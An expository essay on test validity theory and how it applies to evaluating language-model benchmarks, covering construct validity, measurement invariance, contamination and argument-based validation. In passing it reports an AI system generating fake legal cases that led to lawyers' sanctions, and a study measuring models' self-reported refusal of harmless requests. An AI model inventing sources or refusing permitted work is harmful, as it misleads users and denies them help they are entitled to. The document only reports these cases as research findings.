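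They set conditions on blaming the theory, because a tester who could always do so could protect any test forever. Whoever changes the theory must collect new data to test the new version, and should normally do so before publishing it. In the meantime, other people should not base final decisions on the test. Changing the network also redefines the construct. For example, a tester who splits anxiety into passing fear and lasting proneness replaces the old claim about X with a narrower one that needs its own evidence.

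### Separating the trait from the method

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high. The raters had probably formed a general impression of each teacher and let it influence every rating. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske concluded that every test score reflects both a trait and a method, and that researchers need at least two traits and two methods to separate their effects. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant validity* requires weaker agreement between measures of different traits.

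Suppose 30% of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 40% from the method and the rest from random error, and that the traits and methods are all unrelated to one another. Two tests of the same trait by different methods then correlate at 0.3, while two tests of different traits by the same method correlate at 0.4. A researcher who used only questionnaires would conclude that the traits are related.

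Campbell and Fiske therefore arrange all the correlations in a matrix and apply four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate clearly above zero.
2. These correlations exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

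Checking the fourth requirement takes at least three traits, but two are enough to illustrate the others. The middle column below comes from a study of 124 first-year clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. The right-hand column comes from Kelley and Krey's 1934 study of schoolchildren, which used classmates' ratings and a word-association test.

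| Correlation between | Assertive and serious: self-ratings, teammates' ratings | Courtesy and honesty: classmates' ratings, word association |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.46 and 0.31 | 0.13 and 0.12 |
| Different traits, same method | −0.05 and −0.15 | 0.74 and 0.27 |
| Different traits, different methods | −0.04 and −0.15 | 0.06 and 0.14 |

The students' ratings pass because both correlations in the first row are well above everything below them, although 0.31 is modest in itself. The children's scores fail the second and third requirements. Someone who had seen only the classmates' ratings might have taken the correlation of 0.74 as evidence that courteous children are honest.

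Random error explains part of the failure, because the word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28 for courtesy, compared with 0.82 for the classmates' ratings. By Spearman's formula, the two measures could not have correlated above about 0.48 if their errors were independent. The observed 0.13 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.27. The same correction raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty from 0.74 to about 0.91. The classmates hardly distinguished the two traits, and their ratings were only weakly related to the word-association scores.

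Even the successful result depends on which traits the matrix includes. The students also rated talkativeness, and self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness, slightly more than the 0.46 with their ratings of assertiveness. Campbell and Fiske accept that researchers can show a trait to be distinct only from the other traits they include.

Sometimes correlations cast doubt on whether a supposed trait is distinct from another. In 1936, Robert Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test, which Campbell and Fiske treat as three methods, correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.31 and 0.48 with the corresponding parts of the alertness test. There was therefore little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

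When two methods of measuring a trait disagree, both may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. Bridgman would have given each method its own concept from the start. Campbell and Fiske instead asked for at least partial agreement between very different methods, and they wanted this evidence before anyone tested a wider theory. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates with B but not with C. A researcher who measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behaviour may find this pattern only because A and B share a method.

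Most of the matrices they found in the literature did badly, and the method usually accounted for more variance than the trait did. They had not searched exhaustively, but they had not picked out bad examples.

### Reasoning ability in language models

Researchers who build a benchmark for "reasoning" in large language models (LLMs) face the problem that Cronbach and Meehl described, since they have no trusted criterion for it. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that they should design the network before the benchmark. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to have the related abilities that a person who reasons well would have, so a score needs to support more than a claim about one set of puzzles. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead requires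 that the attribute exists and causes differences in scores. Freiesleben prefers the network approach because this requirement is hard to establish for an LLM.

He suggests starting with the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory*, a widely used model of human cognitive abilities with three levels. The top level is a general factor, which explains why people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The lowest level consists of narrow tasks, which for reasoning include continuing sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning a search with several steps.

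In Freiesleben's example, the researcher expects reasoning to correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task. One item might ask for the number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which is 21. The items must represent the task, and the models must not have seen them in training. Two independently built sequence benchmarks should rank models similarly. Anyone choosing a model to fill in tax forms should also check that the score predicts success at that task.

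The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. To establish that it measures reasoning, the researcher must compare it with scores for the other abilities across many models. Desai and colleagues collected this kind of data for 56 benchmarks. If the correlations differ from the expected ones, the researcher must change either the benchmarks or the network of expected relationships.

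Freiesleben also sees a conflict with the theory if a single LLM scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest. But one such model does not seem to be enough to contradict the theory, which describes correlations across a population. A positive correlation below 1 leaves room for individuals with very uneven abilities. Such unevenness would be a serious problem for the theory if it were common among models.

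### Whether the network fixes the meaning

Borsboom and colleagues object that few, if any, psychological terms can be uniquely identified by their relations to other constructs. Freiesleben's small example has the same weakness. Many abilities might correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence, so those two relations cannot establish that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular.

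He replies that networks in psychology are sparse partly because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running more benchmarks on the same LLM is easy. More benchmarks would help with the shortage of data, but a network consists of relations that someone has reason to expect, and a thousand correlations that nobody predicted cannot contradict a theory. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

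A construct can be useful before its meaning is fully settled. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it. Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, develops this idea with tests of implicit attitudes, which infer people's attitudes from tasks such as sorting words and faces, without asking about them. Researchers disagree about whether people can notice such attitudes in themselves and how they acquire them. Feest argues that a test can still be valid to some degree, either for a coarse construct that lumps several phenomena together or for some parts of a construct. Researchers can then use the test's results to help refine the construct, and reassess the test against the refined version. For LLMs, this would support a fairly modest claim, such as that a benchmark measures something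 like reasoning and planning.

Borsboom and colleagues also object that even large correlations are not enough to establish validity. Freiesleben answers that if a real attribute causes the scores, it should also produce correlations, so fit with the network is at least necessary. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of one attribute can fail to correlate if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

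### Whether a human network carries over to models

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory summarises how abilities vary among people, and Freiesleben concedes that they may not vary in the same way among LLMs. He defends the human network as a well-supported starting point that keeps technical terms close to what people mean when they call each other good reasoners. He thinks researchers may eventually have to revise it for LLMs.

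If reasoning and working memory turned out to be unrelated among LLMs, even with good benchmarks, researchers could remove the link between them from the network. But "reasoning" would then mean something different for LLMs, and a user who inferred a good working memory from a high reasoning score would be misled. Keeping the link is also risky. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but researchers who always did so could keep replacing benchmarks until the correlations resembled those found in humans. Cronbach and Meehl's demand for new data offers some protection against this, if researchers test each revised benchmark on models not used in revising it.

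Readers also need to know which network a benchmark's developers used. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist counts only open attacks on others as aggressiveness, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the second sense may convince the first psychologist that it measures something else. Similarly, someone who thinks that reasoning in LLMs has little to do with working memory has no reason to accept a reasoning benchmark because its scores correlate with working memory.

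## Validity as a causal link from attribute to score

Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population. A bathroom scale therefore ranks people by height fairly well, and its readings correlate with many of the things we would expect height to correlate with, but it measures weight. Borsboom and colleagues think that any theory of validity based on correlations will struggle with such cases. Their condition for validity is that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes mercury expand. To validate a reasoning test this way, researchers would have to study what happens between reading a problem and answering it, not only how reasoning relates to other abilities.

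### Why correlation cannot settle the question

Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), illustrates an earlier version of the argument with a thunderstorm. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer, so measurements of the two would probably correlate perfectly. If correlation were validity, a microphone would be a perfectly valid measure of brightness. The causal account avoids this conclusion because brightness has no effect on the microphone.

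Correlations also depend on which people or objects are measured. If a set of rods are all the same length, an accurate metre stick measures each one correctly, but its readings don't correlate with the lengths because neither varies. The causal account requires only that the readings would differ if the lengths did.

Borsboom treats correlations as evidence of validity. He compares validity to truth and validation to the testing of theories, and says that much of the literature confuses validity with validation. On his account, validity is not a matter of degree, and an unreliable test can be valid. For example, a thermometer with a jittery needle still responds to temperature, and its precision is a separate question. He also thinks that differences in intelligence among people cause differences in their IQ scores, but not that one person's intelligence causes that person's score.

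However, "cause" is imprecise. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, asks how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause. If all differences in intelligence must show up in the scores, and nothing else may affect them, no test is valid. A test has a finite number of questions, so it misses small differences, and motivation and mood also affect the scores. But if only some differences in the attribute need to cause some differences in the scores, far too many measures count as valid. For example, if reasoning ability improves school grades and grades raise income, an accurate record of income would be a valid test of reasoning.

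Larroulet Philippi concludes that we sometimes cannot judge an instrument's validity without knowing the research purpose. Borsboom does say that a good test blocks the influence of other attributes, which would count against the income record. But some tests do this better than others, so it is hard to see how he can deny that validity comes in degrees.

### The common-factor model

Statistical models of *latent traits*, unobserved quantities inferred from patterns of answers, can express the causal view. The common-factor model assumes that one trait ξ influences the score on every item:

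xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here νᵢ is a constant for item i, εᵢ is random error, and λᵢ is the item's *loading*, which measures how strongly the trait affects the item. The errors are unrelated to the trait and to one another, so the items correlate only because of the trait.

The model predicts how the items correlate. If we rescale the trait and all the items to a variance of 1, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Take four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56 and items 3 and 4 at 0.30, while items 1 and 3 correlate at 0.48 and items 2 and 4 at 0.35. The product of the first two correlations is 0.168, and so is the product of the last two. These products must be equal for any four items with a single common cause, apart from sampling error, so data can refute the model.

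Even when data fit the common-cause model, they don't show what the cause is. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks may correlate because of the computing power used to train each AI model, which may or may not be the same thing as intelligence.

### Item response theory

Many test items are simply right or wrong, so a straight line is a poor description of how they depend on ability. *Item response theory* models the probability of a correct answer instead. In its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, this probability depends only on the test-taker's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

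P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Ability 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The gap between the two test-takers is 15 percentage points on the easiest item and 23 on the middle one. Their odds of success, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, differ by the same factor on every item, e^(2 − 1) or about 2.7. If the model is correct and the item difficulties are known, testers can therefore compare people who answered different questions, which they cannot do with raw percentages. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1.

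### Measurement invariance

Comparing groups requires a further assumption. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores X, y is a level of the trait and g is a group. Suppose a mathematics problem about cricket has a difficulty of 0 for people who know the rules and 1 for everyone else. At an ability of 1, 73% of those who know the rules solve it and 50% of the others do, so the item violates invariance. Unequal average scores alone do not violate it, since the groups may differ in ability. Researchers often test weaker versions, such as whether the loadings are equal in both groups.

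The cricket problem can still be valid in Borsboom's sense, because mathematical ability affects the answers in both groups. He accepts this, saying that item bias has no direct bearing on validity. A test could therefore be valid for both people and AI models, yet useless for comparing them. Invariance isn't sufficient for a sound comparison either, because scores may depend on the wrong attribute in the same way in both groups.

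### Giving people and language models the same test

Sühr and colleagues consider it an error to treat a language model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without first checking invariance. They illustrate this with a personality item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in answers. When they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item did not load above 0.3 on any other trait.

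This comparison is not very strong evidence. The human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the model figures describe random variation between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

A comparison of many models avoids this problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and used existing answers from 20,993 people. About half the items are reversed, so neurotic people should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", whereas someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

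Let θ now be a respondent's level of the trait and b a tendency to choose high answers whatever the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer is θ + b for ordinary items and 6 − θ + b for reversed ones. If θ and b are uncorrelated across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The averages therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in the tendency.

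For neuroticism it was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, and the other four traits showed the same contrast. Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Such a model can still get an ordinary-looking profile, because reverse-scoring half of its answers brings the average close to the midpoint.

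The problem may be smaller in the best models. The ten proprietary models had less bias. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about double it on openness and extraversion. The results also don't carry over directly to tests of ability, where always choosing the same option earns a low score.

Language models' self-reports can fail to match their behavior even when the questionnaire covers traits specific to language models instead of human personality traits. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five scales with very high internal consistency (at least 0.93). He also had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary prompts.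 The models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them cannot explain the gap.

The verbosity scale had the highest correlation, at 0.40. With 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, but the average makes a strong link unlikely. Contreras suspects that training gives models a consistent way of describing themselves without making their behaviour match it. If so, the answers share a cause other than the disposition the items are meant to measure.

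### What comparisons of behaviour can still support

Counting correct answers is enough to find out whether a model answers more exam questions correctly than law graduates do. This comparison is about behaviour, so it can be true or false whether or not the model and the graduates share a trait. *CogGym* (2026) calls existing cognitive science experiments a natural way to evaluate machine intelligence, partly because researchers know little about how closely models behave like people.

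Invariance matters when the conclusion goes beyond the test. We trust graduates who pass the bar exam to do legal work because, in people, the knowledge that helps with the exam also helps with the work. Sühr and colleagues cite three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for relying on fake cases that an AI system had generated. This is only an anecdote, but few people who could pass the exam would invent a precedent by accident. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that such inferences from human tests depend on plausible assumptions about the mechanisms behind human performance.

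A lack of invariance can also make models look worse than they are. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) objects that AI researchers use this distinction almost only to explain away models' successes, while psychologists also use it to excuse people's failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else is mistaken. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, and evaluators can check for this by comparing the two probabilities.

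### Composites made from their indicators

Some useful scores do not measure a common cause at all. The Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar devised in the early 1950s, summarises the condition of a newborn baby. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. The total does not cause the heartbeat or the skin colour. They determine the total:

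η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + … + γₙyₙ

The yᵢ are the indicators and the γᵢ are their weights, which all equal 1 in the Apgar score. Psychometricians call such a model *formative*, and the common-factor model *reflective*. In a reflective test, the items should correlate, and dropping one makes the score less precise but does not change the trait it measures. In a formative model, the indicators need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the total means. The Apgar score could arguably be treated as reflective, since a lack of oxygen may depress all five signs, but it would then need validating as a test of oxygen supply.

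Borsboom calls constructing composites "indexing" and does not count it as measurement. His example is socioeconomic status, calculated from income, education and neighbourhood. We can ask whether a question about income is a valid measure of income, but he regards the choice of components as a matter of convention and usefulness.

Averages of AI benchmarks look more like composites than measurements of a trait. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, and model B gets 70% and 90%. A wins by 84% to 73% if we pool the questions, but B wins by 80% to 70% if the subjects count equally. An evaluator who claims to measure general intelligence has to explain why law deserves nearly six times the weight of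 chemistry, whereas a law firm choosing a model only has to say that it needs more law than chemistry.

### Looking for causes inside the model

Psychologists can rarely change a person's reasoning ability to see how the score changes, but AI researchers can alter a model's parameters, training data or instructions and repeat the test without the model retaining anything from the first attempt. *Interpretability* research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, allows more specific interventions.

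Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model combined two facts rather than just memorising the answer. The correct answer alone could not show this.

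The Texas experiment explains one answer by one model, which is not enough to validate a benchmark. The causal account concerns differences between test-takers, so researchers would have to find a mechanism that many models have to different degrees, and show that strengthening or weakening it changes their scores across the benchmark. Freiesleben doubts that interpretability can yet support claims about abilities as complex as reasoning, because most of its results concern narrow behaviours such as addition.

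## Validity as a justified argument from score to conclusion

A bathroom scale responds to weight, so it is a valid measure of weight on the causal account. But a doctor who reads 100 kg and concludes that a patient has too much body fat also relies on the patient's height and assumes that the extra weight isn't muscle. If the patient is a tall weightlifter, the conclusion may be wrong even though the scale works. Many testing specialists therefore call interpretations and uses of scores valid or invalid, rather than the tests.

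The psychologist Samuel Messick gave this view its best-known statement in 1989, when he defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he adds that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test. Suppose a child gets most words wrong in a dictated spelling test. A teacher can safely say that the child misspelled the words, but must rule out deafness, inattention and lack of effort before saying that the child cannot spell them. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, points out that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it.

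### Stating the argument, then testing it

Messick's definition gives testers little guidance on which evidence to collect. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the literature explained how to run each kind of validity study but not which ones to run.

His solution, which he developed further in 1992 and 2013, has two parts. The first, the *interpretive argument*, is to set out the inferences that lead from a score to a conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind them. The second, the *validity argument*, is to examine whether those inferences and assumptions are plausible, concentrating on the most doubtful. Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, thinks there is really only one argument, the validity argument, but both tasks are still necessary.

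Kane's main example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which must take a remedial course first. The college assumes that:

- students need algebra to succeed in calculus;
- the test measures the algebra they need, reliably and without systematic error;
- students above the cutoff know enough algebra, and those below it don't;
- the remedial course improves students' chances in calculus;
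- students who pass the test would gain little from the remedial course.

Suppose that students who fail the test have a 30% chance of passing calculus, and that the remedial course does not change that chance. The test correctly identifies students who are likely to fail calculus, but the college has no good reason to send them to the course. To find this out, the college would have to study the course as well as the test.

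Kane's later work distinguishes four kinds of inference, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* summarises for practitioners. Scoring turns a student's answers into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the student performs under test conditions in general. Extrapolation treats it as a sign of performance outside the test, such as in calculus lectures, and the last inference leads to a decision.

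### From measured error to expected error

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine learning. They recommend four steps:

1. Define the intended inference, including its scope and any intermediate inferences.
2. State conditions under which each inference would be valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then check it again.

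The simplest inference goes from a model's error on a test set to its error on new cases of the same kind. Let f be a model that labels images, and let the test set contain n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. A function ℓ measures how wrong each answer is, for example 0 for a correct label and 1 for an incorrect one. The *empirical error* is the average over the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

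The *expected error* is the average over the whole population of images and labels, written (X, Y), from which the test images come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate the expected error directly, because the population is unknown and may be unlimited. It is a modest kind of ideal criterion, and the empirical error is its computable substitute. Three conditions together justify the substitution:

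- The test data are independent of the model. A model that has memorised the test answers has an empirical error of 0, whatever its expected error.
- The test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Fifty photographs of the same dog are not fifty independent cases.
- The test set is large enough. At an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.3 with 10,000.

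These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, researchers can tolerate some dependence between the model and the test data, but they may then need a much larger test set for the same precision.

Broader conclusions require more inferences, each with conditions of its own:

| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Empirical error | Expected error on the same problem | The three above |
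| Extrapolation | Expected error on one benchmark | Error on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold across related problems and data, and are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | Error across benchmarks | Error on the task in general | Problem, data and metric represent the task |
| Predictability | Lowest error any model achieves | Lowest error possible | Diverse models, enough data, relevant features measured |
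| Decision | Performance on the task | A course of action | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful side effects |

### From ImageNet to progress in image classification

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual challenge, programs made five guesses about which of 1,000 classes each image belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among them. The lowest reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers widely took this as progress in image classification, and Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what would justify that conclusion.

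Generalisation is fairly well supported. The test set has about 100,000 images, roughly 100 per class, so the standard error at an error rate of 3.57% is about 0.06 percentage points. Independence is more doubtful, because researchers used the same data for years and could copy designs that happened to suit it. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure, and models did about 11–14% worse on it. Newer models lost less than older ones, whereas adaptation to the old images should have made them lose more, since their designers had had longer to adapt. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected.

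That explanation strengthens the case for generalisation but weakens the case for extrapolation. Error rates that change this much when researchers try to repeat the same procedure are unlikely to carry over to quite different images. Accuracy also dropped substantially on other new datasets, and even small distortions of an image can reduce it sharply.

Conceptualisation depends on whether ImageNet captures what people mean by image classification. The organisers drew most of the classes at random from a database of more than 5,000, but later included 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder. Each image has only one official label, although about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. To compensate, a model is allowed five guesses and is marked correct if any of them matches the label, but this is a crude fix. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer,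 tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct. If the dog is sitting in a street, "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" is arguably a better answer, but it counts as an error.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the inference that a model with 3.57% error on ImageNet has about that error on image classification in general. They accept the weaker inference that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks, because the ranking of models stays mostly the same across datasets. This is enough to support a claim of progress, since we can know that newer models are better without knowing how good they are.

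### Whether life outcomes are unpredictable

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average. The best scores among the 160 submissions were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent losing a job. These low scores do not by themselves show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

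Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation well supported because the organisers scored the models on data that were not yet public. But every model could also have done poorly because the data were inadequate. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. Some outcomes are also easier to predict in other groups. In a study of people in their 40s, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same metric. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that predictions from typically available data are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

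### How far a claim goes beyond the test

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also start from the claim. They first ask whether it concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a construct such as reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured that same thing. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured.

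They illustrate this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

| Claim based on GPQA accuracy | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects | The questions cover the subjects well, and results hold on other tests of this kind |
| The model can answer scientific questions generally | Also, GPQA scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams |
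| The model has general reasoning ability | Also, scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and memorised knowledge doesn't explain them |

Experts wrote GPQA's questions, and experts scored higher on the test than non-experts. Salaudeen and colleagues count this as evidence that the test assesses specialised knowledge. It is much weaker evidence for the third claim, because a model could also do well by absorbing that knowledge in training.

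Wallach and colleagues begin with a concept and build an instrument for it. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow the reverse, starting with an existing benchmark and asking which claims it can support, because nobody can build a new test for every claim. A benchmark that fails as a test of reasoning may still be a good test of something narrower. Which claims a benchmark supports can have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models have more obligations.

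### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark developers justify their tests in practice. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model's screening reduced these to 522. In a check on 50 papers, the screening achieved an F1 score of 84%, a measure that combines how many relevant papers it kept with how many of those it kept were relevant. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 papers and coded each one for how it defined, tested and scored its subject, and for what it claimed. The eight recommendations that came out of the review appear below, with findings that bear on each:

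| Recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | 78.2% of papers gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only the phenomenon | 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, which can be a difficulty in itself |
| Choose representative tasks | 12.3% relied solely on readily accessible datasets |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
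| Prepare for contamination, meaning test items in the training data | On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models did markedly worse when given new questions of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | 16.0% reported uncertainty or statistical tests |
| Analyse errors | GSM8K's developers did not, though later researchers used such an analysis to improve models |
| Justify construct validity | 53.4% offered some evidence of it |

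The 16.0% figure is perhaps the most worrying, because this omission is easy to fix. Suppose two models score 72% and 75% on 300 questions. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, so the second model's lead could easily be luck.

The 53.4% includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, so the share with convincing evidence is presumably smaller. Only 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 32.4% with a human baseline.

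The review's own coding has reliability problems. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement beyond chance was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this would mean giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. The review's percentages are reliable enough to show that statistical testing is rare, but small differences between them mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

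Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths problems. They are less satisfied with its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. GSM8K's developers attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score could reflect weakness in either. Bean and colleagues recommend estimating how much each problem demands of each skill.

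### Whether anything settles the question

If validity covers every interpretation, use and consequence of a score, validation may never end. According to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, Messick seemed to imply that every kind of evidence is necessary for every validation, and a full study of consequences would add "monumental effort". Kane also warned that if an essentially infinite range of studies could be relevant, no limited set clearly counts as enough, and testers will tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

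Kane replies that a written argument limits what researchers have to check. The college needs evidence about the algebra test, the cutoff and the remedial course, but it doesn't need to know how test scores relate to students' personalities. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow his comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge. The whole argument can fail if one inference does, so researchers should check the weakest first. This makes some negative verdicts fairly easy to reach. If the remedial course doesn't help, evidence that the test is reliable can't justify sending students to it.

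Positive verdicts are harder to settle. Kane warns that hidden assumptions are particularly troublesome, and people can miss them even when the argument is written down. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend stricter standards where errors could do more harm, so a claim about reasoning needs stronger support if hospitals will use the model to prioritise patients than if people will use it to solve puzzles. That is sensible for decisions, but it means two people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

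The fourth step creates another difficulty because an evaluator can make almost any claim defensible by narrowing it. The claim that a model answered 84% of these questions correctly on one occasion needs very little defence, but few people are interested in it. Even when the claim is narrow, readers may draw the broader conclusion if the benchmark's name contains the word "reasoning".

### What the argument leaves out about the construct

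Kane's procedure may seem evasive to someone who wants to know what reasoning is and whether language models have it. It requires researchers to defend their assumptions about a construct but doesn't specify what the construct is. Borsboom and colleagues at least give a definite condition for validity, which is that the attribute exists and causes differences in scores.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the philosopher Brian Hood, reply that the two accounts answer different questions. The causal account describes what it is for a test to measure something, and the argument-based account describes how researchers can justify an inference from its scores. They adopt two further conditions from Kane for claims about constructs. Researchers need a plausible theory of the construct and its relations to other constructs, and the test must sample the observable behaviour that the theory connects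 with the construct. The theory could be a nomological network or a causal model.

The argument-based account is therefore compatible with its rivals but also depends on them. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that such conditions are easier to state than to meet, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks an explicit nomological network. The procedure can identify the premise missing from an argument that a model can reason, but it cannot supply that premise.

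Many practical claims don't need that premise. If accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on university linear algebra questions, people can use it to make that prediction even if they disagree about what mathematical reasoning is. Salaudeen and colleagues take this point from Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 against treating every kind of validity as part of construct validity.

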